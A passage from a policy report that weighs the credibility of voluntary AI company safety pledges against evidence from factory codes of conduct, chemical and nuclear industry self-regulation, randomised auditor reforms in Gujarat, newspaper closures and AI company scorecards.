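| Health and safety | 44% | 73% | 71% |
| Environment | 69% | 85% | 82% |

The gaps barely changed when the researchers allowed for differences between the factories. The frequency of HP's audits, HP's spending at the factory, managers' attendance at HP's training and product specialisation did not predict better compliance. Neither did publishing a corporate social responsibility report, the factory feature most like an AI safety pledge. These results are compatible with the large differences within countries that Toffel and colleagues found. A factory's country predicted its behaviour better than the other features researchers could measure, but much of the variation had unmeasured causes.

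Fieldwork suggested why the countries differed. In Guadalajara, Mexico, HP's auditors found that factories were mistreating agency workers, for example by testing them for pregnancy before hiring. CEREAL, a local labour organisation, then set up a complaints system with the employers. It handled over 4,000 claims, typically in one to three months, compared with one to three years in court. By 2009 none of HP's Mexican suppliers was breaking the code's rules on agency workers.

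HP also pressed its suppliers in China, where there were few independent organisations to work with. One factory in Shenzhen responded to a bad audit by setting up a branch of the official trade union, run by one of the factory's own human resources managers. A year later, only three of the 16 workers the auditors interviewed knew the union existed, and the factory was underpaying overtime. An AI company could similarly satisfy a pledge by appointing a safety team that reports to the executive who most wants to release the next model.

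Chinese law was stricter than this record suggests, since it limited overtime to 36 hours a month. But managers told the researchers that local labour officials, worried about jobs and orders, had assured them the limit would not be enforced until overtime reached nearly three times that level. Enforcement depended on whether officials valued the rule more than the output, and a government in any country may face the same choice over a leading AI company.

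The wording of HP's code made some promises easier to keep. It required suppliers to respect freedom of association "in accordance with local laws", so a Chinese factory could pass even though its workers could not legally form an independent union. AI companies that set their own thresholds for dangerous models can likewise make their pledges easier to keep.

Between their first and latest audits, suppliers in all countries improved most on restricted substances in products, where compliance rose from 50% to 84%. Compliance on wages stayed at 57%, and on working hours it rose only from 22% to 30%. Wages and hours are central to a factory's costs, so this is roughly what the theory of costly promises predicts, although Distelhorst and colleagues note that auditors also became stricter about unpaid training time.

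The study does not prove that independent organisations caused the difference between China and the developing countries. China is a single case that differs from Mexico in many other ways, and it introduced new labour laws in 2008, near the end of the study period. HP's own staff did most of the audits, but outside auditors also visited 29 of the factories, and their results were fairly close to HP's.

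### Symbolic adoption

The Shenzhen union is an example of symbolic adoption, which means signing a code without changing what the organisation does. This can happen without a deliberate lie, as when a chief executive signs in good faith and then leaves the work to a department with no budget or authority.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American companies keep promises to police themselves. They examined industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had made such a promise to the Environmental Protection Agency under a policy that offered lower penalties to companies that found and reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had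 a poor record of obeying the law.

Inspection and threats, which are often both called "pressure", therefore had different effects. A company that promises to police itself to escape a penalty may do just enough to escape it. Regular inspection makes it harder for the company to let the work lapse. For an AI pledge, this suggests asking whether anyone will inspect the company later and whether it signed freely. The 2026 accord does poorly on inspection until the auditors start work. It is hard to tell whether a company signed freely if the president, or a ministry's alliance, asked it to sign.

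Short and Toffel also found that companies with bad records were the least likely to keep their promises, which is discouraging because these are the companies outsiders would most like to see improve.

Companies that join the United Nations Global Compact endorse ten broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report on their own progress every year. The UN can expel a company for failing to report, but it does not check whether the company kept the principles. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Berliner and Prakash compared members and non-members among nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse on the more expensive and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and better only on superficial ones. Working courts and a free press in the United States were evidently not enough to make such a loose code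 effective.

ISO 14001 is stricter because it requires an outside audit. In a 2013 study of its spread around the world, Berliner and Prakash treat certification as a way for companies to signal good environmental management where government is weak. The study covers who joins, but not whether joining reduces pollution.

Another 2013 cross-country study by Potoski and Prakash found that wider use of ISO 14001 was associated with lower sulphur dioxide emissions, mainly in countries with lax environmental law, but not with cleaner water. Where the law is already strict, factories may already do most of what certification requires.

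This is compatible with the factory studies, in which factories complied more fully with codes where public institutions were stronger, because the studies measured different things. A factory in a weakly governed country can improve a great deal because of a code and still comply less fully than one in a well-governed country. Similarly, a Chinese AI developer that joined a strict international code could become much safer than it would otherwise have been but still give outsiders less reason for confidence than a competitor elsewhere.

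### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. A code is therefore better evidence that the public distrusts an industry than that the industry has solved a safety problem.

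The code contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. It required members to keep reducing waste and releases without saying by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement with a programme to use less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of their study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

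King and Lenox tested the programme using the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type, so that large plants would not look worse just because of their size.

Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to join the programme. They may have joined for help in reducing emissions, or to deflect criticism. They did not catch up after joining, and in the main analysis members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began cutting emissions faster while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox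 suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

The finding that members were slower is less certain than the finding that they were no faster. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

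Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling to reduce pollution, and better if those that join were already planning to clean up. To correct for this, they used conditions at a company's other plants, which could affect its decision to join but not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

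Using this method on 2,735 plants observed between 1988 and 2001, they again found that members did not reduce their pollution relative to similar non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to its size, by 7% to 9%. The average plant was cutting this figure by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year of progress. The method relies on the debatable assumption that companies don't pass cleaner technology from one plant to another.

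In a separate 2013 study, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by roughly two-thirds. The code may have worked for accidents, even without outside checks, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Similarly, AI companies should be easier to trust when they promise to protect their model weights from theft, which would hurt them directly, than when they promise to hold back a profitable model to protect other people.

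None of these results covers the current programme. Members had no third-party certification before 2002, but the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* states that companies must now have outside audits to confirm they meet the requirements.

### Peer review of nuclear plants after Chernobyl

American nuclear companies set up a stronger system, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends experts, many borrowed from other power companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The industry's chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. INPO can also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO has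 twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 raised the question of whether a voluntary code could work across the Iron Curtain. It spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe and turned public opinion against nuclear power even in countries whose reactors had little in common with the Soviet design, so operators everywhere had a selfish interest in how well their Soviet counterparts ran their plants. Walter Marshall, head of Britain's state electricity generator, led an effort to organise them, and operators from both blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. It had regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London, so no single government or bloc was in charge.

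WANO began by having staff from Soviet-designed and Western plants visit each other's sites, and members shared information about mishaps that could have been worse. Its inspections, called peer reviews, began later, at Hungary's Paks plant in 1992. A team from other operators spends about two weeks or more at a plant, watching staff work, interviewing them and comparing what it sees with WANO's standards. It then tells the managers what they need to improve. By 2010 every operating commercial nuclear power station had hosted at least one review.

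WANO keeps the reports confidential, and the system would probably not have spread so far otherwise. A Soviet or Ukrainian engineer could admit a mistake to a visiting French engineer without the press or a prosecutor learning of it, and an American company could do the same without alarming its shareholders. Confidentiality also let governments that distrusted each other permit the visits, since the findings were unlikely to appear in a rival's propaganda.

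But someone living near a reactor can find out only that WANO reviewed it, not what the reviewers found or whether the operator fixed any problems. In 2002 the Japanese operator TEPCO, a WANO member, admitted that it had falsified safety records for years. A former inspector at a contractor brought the case to light. The public could not tell whether WANO's reviewers had ever noticed anything wrong.

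The 2011 disaster at TEPCO's Fukushima plant exposed another weakness. WANO's reviews had focused on how people ran a plant, and much less on whether its design could withstand something like a large tsunami. Members then agreed to more frequent reviews with a wider scope, including emergency preparation and some aspects of design. Reviewers can miss the most important danger if it falls outside the scope of their review, and the 2026 accord's auditors face the same risk.

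It is hard to tell how much the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has improved nuclear safety, because nearly every operator belongs, leaving no comparison group, and severe accidents are too rare to show a trend. WANO is stronger evidence that companies in rival political systems will let each other's experts into their plants than that outsiders should believe those companies' promises.

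### How far the comparison with AI holds

A brand can stop ordering from a factory that breaks the code. Large business customers have similar power over AI companies, because many use a model over the internet and could switch to a competitor's. The US Department of Defense's break with Anthropic showed that a big customer can leave, although the cause was not a broken safety pledge. A customer usually wants the newest model as soon as possible, so it is unlikely to enforce a promise to delay one. Customers also have no leverage over the developer of an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

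Even in manufacturing, brands' threat to leave suppliers was weaker than it sounds. After repeated audits, 70% of HP's suppliers still broke the rules on working hours, and HP kept buying from them. Brands that want low prices and fast delivery have reason to forgive violations.

The second advantage of factory codes was repeated inspection. Factories that HP audited more than once received about 1.5 audits a year, and the auditors used much the same checklist in every country. AI has only a partial equivalent, because the 2026 accord gives its auditors no common standard and the European AI Office has so far mainly requested documents. Audits of AI are also harder to time, because a developer may release several models between annual audits, while a factory building changes slowly.

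A trained auditor can often find violations by visiting a factory, for example by seeing a blocked fire exit or comparing time sheets with what workers say about their hours. Some AI promises are as easy to check, such as a promise to publish a safety framework or to make a released model refuse certain requests. But an auditor would need access to an AI company's internal records, computer systems and staff to find out whether it had skipped a test, set a threshold too high or left its model weights poorly guarded.

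Factory audits missed serious dangers too. LeBaron and Lister (2015), in *Benchmarking global supply chains*, note that the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, only months after passing an audit. They also found that retailers audited only small portions of their supply chains and tended to leave out the parts where abuse was most likely. An AI audit that covered only released models would have a similar gap, since this year's break-ins involved models that companies were still testing.

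AI pledges also have far fewer signatories to compare. Researchers studying thousands of factories in dozens of countries could try to separate the effect of a free press from that of wealth or industry. Mistral AI is the only signatory from the European Union, so nobody can tell from its conduct whether France makes AI pledges more credible or the company has unusual managers. Factories' behaviour was also easy to measure because they broke their codes every day, whereas an AI company might only once have to decide whether to pause a dangerous model.

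For that kind of promise, nuclear power is the closer comparison, since the danger is also rare, severe and able to cross borders. But OpenAI and Alibaba compete for customers, unlike power stations in Ukraine and Ohio, and an engineer from one company who spent two weeks inspecting the other's safeguards would learn things worth billions. The power stations also already answered to national regulators that could shut them down. If AI companies wanted their own version of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), they would probably have to begin as the nuclear operators did, by telling each other about accidents, before they allowed competitors to inspect their safeguards.

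## Experiments and natural experiments on auditors, newspapers and contracts

Factories in countries with a free press break fewer of their buyers' rules, but those countries differ from the rest in so many other ways that the press may not be the cause. A better test compares companies that are alike except that only some have, say, an independent auditor or a local newspaper. Researchers can create that difference at random in an experiment, or study a natural experiment, where an outside event such as a newspaper closing creates it.

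### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, which sent its report to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

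Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system in 2009 and 2010. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put about half the plants into a new system with four changes:

1. Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it.
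2. Central payment. A common fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Back-checks. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. Accuracy pay. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

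Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat auditors' measurements at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. These plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were probably making up numbers.

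Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from firms that were already more honest volunteering for the reform.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because they discharged less into water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator ordered or threatened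 closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we cannot tell from the lottery which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, plants would still look for a lenient auditor.

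### The external auditor in the 2026 accord

Under the 2026 accord, each AI company will choose and pay its own auditor, which was the main feature of the old Gujarat system. The accord is weaker in one respect, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, while Gujarat's had to send their reports to a regulator. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to accept a narrow scope or word a bad finding gently.

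In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) criticised the accord for not specifying who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude its biggest risks from the audit, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the company, published methods and a separate check on the quality of their work.

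Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so her firm would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors. Her criticism is still correct, and anyone can confirm it by reading the accord. Her remedies are more doubtful. Gujarat already had qualified, certified auditors and a limit on how long they could keep a client, yet they still filed many false reports. Her proposed quality check resembles the back-checks, but she does not propose that someone other than the developer choose or pay the auditor, a change that was central to the Gujarat reform.

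Defenders of the accord could reply that strict standards make little sense for a profession that hardly exists. No public body audits frontier models on the scale that six large developers would need. Desai partly concedes this when she writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms understand controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The companies also had only four weeks between agreeing to the December deadline and meeting it.

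A shortage of auditors is a fair reason to start with modest audits, but not a reason to let the companies choose their auditors. If only a handful of teams can do the work, the six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the teams. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn about a complicated client, as it would here. They also consider whether auditors might be more honest in a market with few of them, since each has a valuable reputation to lose, but they say recent American history suggests otherwise when nobody oversees the auditors.

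Back-checks would be harder to copy because, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, there is no agreed way to measure whether a company's safety team has enough authority. A second team could at least rerun a random fifth of the tests for dangerous capabilities and compare the scores.

The auditors' independence would also depend on who ran the fund. In Gujarat, the researchers held the lottery and raised the money, and they had no stake in any plant. If a White House task force or a Chinese ministry assigned the auditors, the auditors would depend less on the company but more on a government that might want the model released. Foreigners would have more reason to trust a fund that no single government controlled.

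### Newspapers in American towns

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, used 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015 to test whether local papers reduce corporate misconduct. They followed 10,647 factories, shops and other facilities of listed companies, of which 1,357 were in counties that lost a paper. Federal records showed which facilities broke rules on matters such as workplace safety, pollution and fraud.

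In the three years after a newspaper closure, violations at local facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with facilities elsewhere in the same state. The penalty figure is less precise, and the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Most facilities pay no penalty in most years, and the method used (the logarithm of one plus the penalty) gives a percentage that depends partly on whether penalties are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars.

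Local decline could both close a newspaper and weaken safety standards, so Heese and colleagues looked for evidence that the closures themselves mattered. Facilities in the affected counties had not been getting worse before the paper closed. The result also held when they compared facilities of the same company in the same year. It was concentrated where losing a paper should matter most, among large and widely covered companies and in counties with few newspapers.

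The study also used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website. Craigslist took advertising revenue from newspapers and drove some out of business, but it had no obvious direct effect on how nearby factories treated their workers. Newspaper closures linked to its arrival were also followed by more violations.

The records include only the violations that officials caught. Newspapers help expose wrongdoing, so a newspaper's closure could hide some of the increase, and the true effect may be larger. Among facilities that report their toxic emissions to the government, emissions rose by about 18% after a newspaper closed.

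Earlier research suggested that local papers might have less effect on corporate conduct because they depend on local companies for advertising and on those companies' employees for subscriptions. Heese and colleagues also cite a study which found that critical coverage of executive pay did not lead companies to change it. The press may be better at discouraging clear violations than at changing practices that executives are willing to defend, and a company can defend weakening its AI safety framework more easily than locking a fire exit.

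In *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, journalists said in interviews that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies can partly replace a lost local paper. All three watch leading AI developers such as OpenAI, which therefore do not depend on one town's newspaper to expose them. Local newspaper closures are more useful as evidence about developers that few independent reporters cover, either because the developer is small or because its government restricts reporters.

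### Foreign newspapers in Russia

A company in a country with a weak press may still care about foreign newspapers. In the late 1990s, controlling owners of Russian companies often cheated other shareholders, for example by issuing themselves new shares at low prices. Business magnates or the state controlled much of the Russian press, so the Hermitage Fund, a foreign-run investment fund with stakes in many of these companies, took stories of this cheating to British and American newspapers.

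In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied whether press coverage of corporate abuses worked between 1999 and 2002. Outrageous abuses attract more coverage and are also more likely to provoke a reaction from others, so coverage could look effective when it was not. They therefore used the shares Hermitage held at the start of the period. Hermitage pushed for coverage of abuses at companies in which it held shares, which gave some abuses more publicity than their seriousness alone would have brought.

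The extra coverage made companies more likely to reverse an abuse. Zingales estimates that one more article in the Financial Times or The Wall Street Journal raised the chance of reversal by five percentage points, for example from 20% to 25%. Coverage seems to have worked by putting pressure on both the companies and Russian regulators.

Hermitage could also sue, lobby officials or organise other shareholders, and it had most reason to do so at companies whose shares it held. Those efforts may account for some of the five points.

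Even so, this is the most encouraging evidence for holding a Chinese or Emirati developer to a pledge from abroad, because it suggests that foreign reporting can change a company's behaviour where domestic reporting is weak. This was easier in Russia partly because companies wanted foreign investors, who read those newspapers and disliked being cheated. Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong, has some exposure of this kind, while DeepSeek is unlisted. Zingales also reports that coverage worked only when a company had violated a widely accepted norm. Most people agree that owners should not steal from shareholders, but they do not yet agree on how much testing an AI model needs before release.

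Hermitage had a financial interest in getting the stories published, but an AI company's investors may not. Governments can also shut out foreign critics, as Russia did in 2005 when it barred Hermitage's head, Bill Browder, from entering the country.

### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

After the Rana Plaza collapse of 2013, clothing companies set up two rival safety schemes. A mostly European group of brands, including H&M and Primark, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions. North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Joining either scheme was voluntary, but companies that joined the Accord signed a contract that the unions could enforce.

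| Term | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Main members | More than 200 brands, mostly European, and trade unions | Over 20 North American brands |
| Who governed it | Companies and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | Companies and outside directors, with no unions as parties |
| If a brand broke its promise | Unions could take it to arbitration and enforce the decision in its home country's courts | Other members could act against it, but unions could not |
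| Inspections | Independent, at every member's suppliers | Independent, at every member's suppliers |
| Length | Five years, then extended | Five years |

Most American retailers refused to join the Accord because they objected to its binding terms and open-ended financial commitment, according to Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?*. Gap said it would sign if the Accord changed how disputes could reach the courts. That clause probably frightened American companies more than others because it would be enforced in a company's home country, and lawsuits are common and expensive in the United States. Strong courts make a binding promise more credible, but they can also make companies less willing to give one. Two American companies, PVH and Abercrombie & Fitch, signed anyway.

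The sources disagree about how much the Accord required brands to pay. Dollars & Sense describes direct funding of up to $2.5 million per company for repairs and a duty to ensure that someone paid for all the necessary work. NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) repeats an earlier finding that neither scheme firmly obliged brands to fund repairs. The Accord's text left room for dispute because it required brands to agree terms with their suppliers that made repairs financially feasible.

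Unions did use the arbitration clause. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases in The Hague against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and failing to help make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million. Their names remain confidential, so they were penalized without their customers being told.

By the end of 2018, the Accord and the Alliance each reported that their factories had completed roughly 90% of the repairs their inspectors had called for. The Accord's binding contract may still have made a difference, because many factories supplied members of both schemes, so pressure from the Accord also produced repairs that the Alliance could count. Both schemes could also improve their figures by dropping factories that refused to make repairs. The Alliance might have been less strict without a tougher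 rival to compare itself with.

Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord with changing how brands bought clothes and giving factory owners strong reasons to make repairs. He attributes this to its legal force, the unions' power within it, brands' responsibility for the effects of their buying, and their duty to stop buying from unsafe factories. As in Gujarat, these features were introduced together, and the companies that joined the Accord may already have cared more about safety, so comparing the two schemes cannot isolate the contract's effect. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* credits both schemes with better conditions in many factories but warns that they are not "panaceas".

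*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) is the only randomised trial among these studies. Boudreau worked with 29 Alliance buyers, which had promised to make their suppliers follow a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. The buyers enforced the law for almost a year at 41 factories chosen at random from 84. Compliance improved at those factories and measures of physical safety improved slightly, without a significant loss of efficiency. But badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

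This trial shows that buyers in a voluntary scheme can make suppliers behave better, but not what makes the buyers keep their own promises. The second question is the relevant one for AI companies, because a developer that signs a pledge is in Walmart's position, not the factory's. Under the Accord, buyers made their promises to a party that could enforce them. None of the four AI pledges does this. A developer could sign a contract with, for example, a group of its customers or a foreign safety institute, and an arbitrator could order it to pay if it skipped a promised test. More than 170 countries, including the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. The same contract could bind developers in all of these countries, although a court might refuse to enforce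 an award it thought harmed national security.

### From factories to AI developers

The Gujarat trial provides the strongest evidence about its own setting, because the lottery made the two groups of plants alike except for the reform. The newspaper study relies on the assumption that counties that lost a paper would otherwise have followed the same path as other counties, and its checks support this well. The Russian study relies on a stronger assumption, that Hermitage's shareholdings affected the outcome only through the press.

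The Gujarat auditors had a conflict of interest because the plants they audited paid them, and Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for outside audits share the problem. They point to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AI auditors in California or Beijing would probably face the same conflict, even though OpenAI is very different from a plant in Gujarat. Honest audits are less likely to change AI developers' behaviour than they were to change the plants'. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because a regulator with legal powers read the reports, and most of the violations in the newspaper study were also breaches of law. An honest report that a developer has broken a voluntary pledge may bring no penalty, except under laws such as California's SB 53.

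The sums in these studies are also much smaller than those an AI developer may face. The median yearly penalty in the newspaper study was about $15,000, and the Gujarat plants were small and medium-sized businesses. A somewhat higher chance of exposure can change how such a business behaves when obeying the rules is fairly cheap, but it would matter far less to a developer that expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model.

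## Scorecards of what AI companies did with their pledges

The auditors that six companies promised in the 2026 accord have yet to report, so outsiders mostly rely on scorecards to judge whether AI companies kept their earlier pledges. Researchers and campaigners compile these largely from what the companies publish, so scorecards are better at identifying companies that disclose little than companies that break their promises.

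### The White House commitments of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House pledge by July 2024, the original seven and nine that joined later. They split the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the White House text, and looked for public evidence up to 31 December 2024. A company's score is the share of indicators it satisfied.

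The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
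| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's summary and tables differ on Palantir, a data analytics company. In the summary, the average is 17% and 11 companies, including Palantir, score zero. In the tables, Palantir gets full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies with zero. Protecting weights ranks last with either figure.

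One of the indicators for protecting weights shows where the zeros came from. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", which watches for employees who might steal the weights. The researchers scored this promise as follows:

1. They collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports and policies, and used an AI search engine to look for more. They ignored leaks and press reports.
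2. Two of them scored each company separately and gave a source and a quotation for each score. Across all the indicators they agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.
3. Anthropic got the point because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme.
4. Adobe got zero, with the note "No relevant evidence found". Amazon got zero because they found nothing specific to Nova, its main model.

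Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, so it very probably watches for insider threats somewhere. Its score of zero means the researchers found no public proof that it does. They acknowledge this and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would have scored the same as one that left them unguarded.

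The method was too generous elsewhere. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks on watermarking, which explains much of the 92%. Anthropic gained four of its 24 points this way and would score 77% without those indicators. The researchers also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when they undermined those steps in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

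Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The gap doesn't show that the association or the pledge changed what companies did, because large AI developers have more staff to write safety documents, and some were testing their models before they signed anything. All 16 companies published what their models can do, but they need to do that to sell the models.

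The study also provides little evidence about differences between countries, because 14 of the 16 companies are American. The other two are Canada's Cohere, which scored 43%, and Britain's Stability AI, which scored 37%.

Some of the zero scores would be harder to defend now, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect their model weights. Meta lost a few points in 2024 for saying nothing about this, and the same silence could now lead to a fine. The companies had also said they would follow the 2023 commitments until regulation covered the same issues, so they could now argue that laws like SB 53 have replaced parts of the pledge.

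It is harder to tell whether companies share more information than they used to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not name the companies or the incidents. OpenAI had earned a point in the White House study for agreeing to share information with a US government institute. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, though SB 53 requires some such reports.

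### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Elon Musk was an early supporter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its index covers much more than pledges, including tests of models, safety research, lawsuits and lobbying.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators grouped into six domains. They also sent each company a survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the domains that matched each reviewer's expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

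| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C (C+ in the index's text) | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google | US | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Zhipu | China | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral AI | France | F | 0.33 | No |

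One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". No region did well, but the five American companies averaged 1.78, more than twice the Chinese average of 0.74.

The next table converts the letter grades in each domain into numbers and averages them by country, so the figures are approximate.

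| Domain | US (five companies) | China (three) | France (Mistral AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The gap between American and Chinese companies almost disappears in the current harms domain, where Alibaba and Zhipu each got a C-, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F). This domain relies least on what companies write about themselves, because it includes standard safety tests that outsiders can run on the models. Alibaba did better on these tests than reviewers had expected. Some of the Chinese companies' low marks in other domains may therefore be due more to missing documents than to how dangerous their models are.

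Another explanation is that American courts and newspapers expose more of the harm that American companies do. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. If a Chinese company had a similar problem, the reviewers might never hear of it.

Even the leading companies got a C+ for risk assessment. No company had run a controlled experiment to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had let truly independent experts review its safety tests.

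### What the Chinese grades reflect

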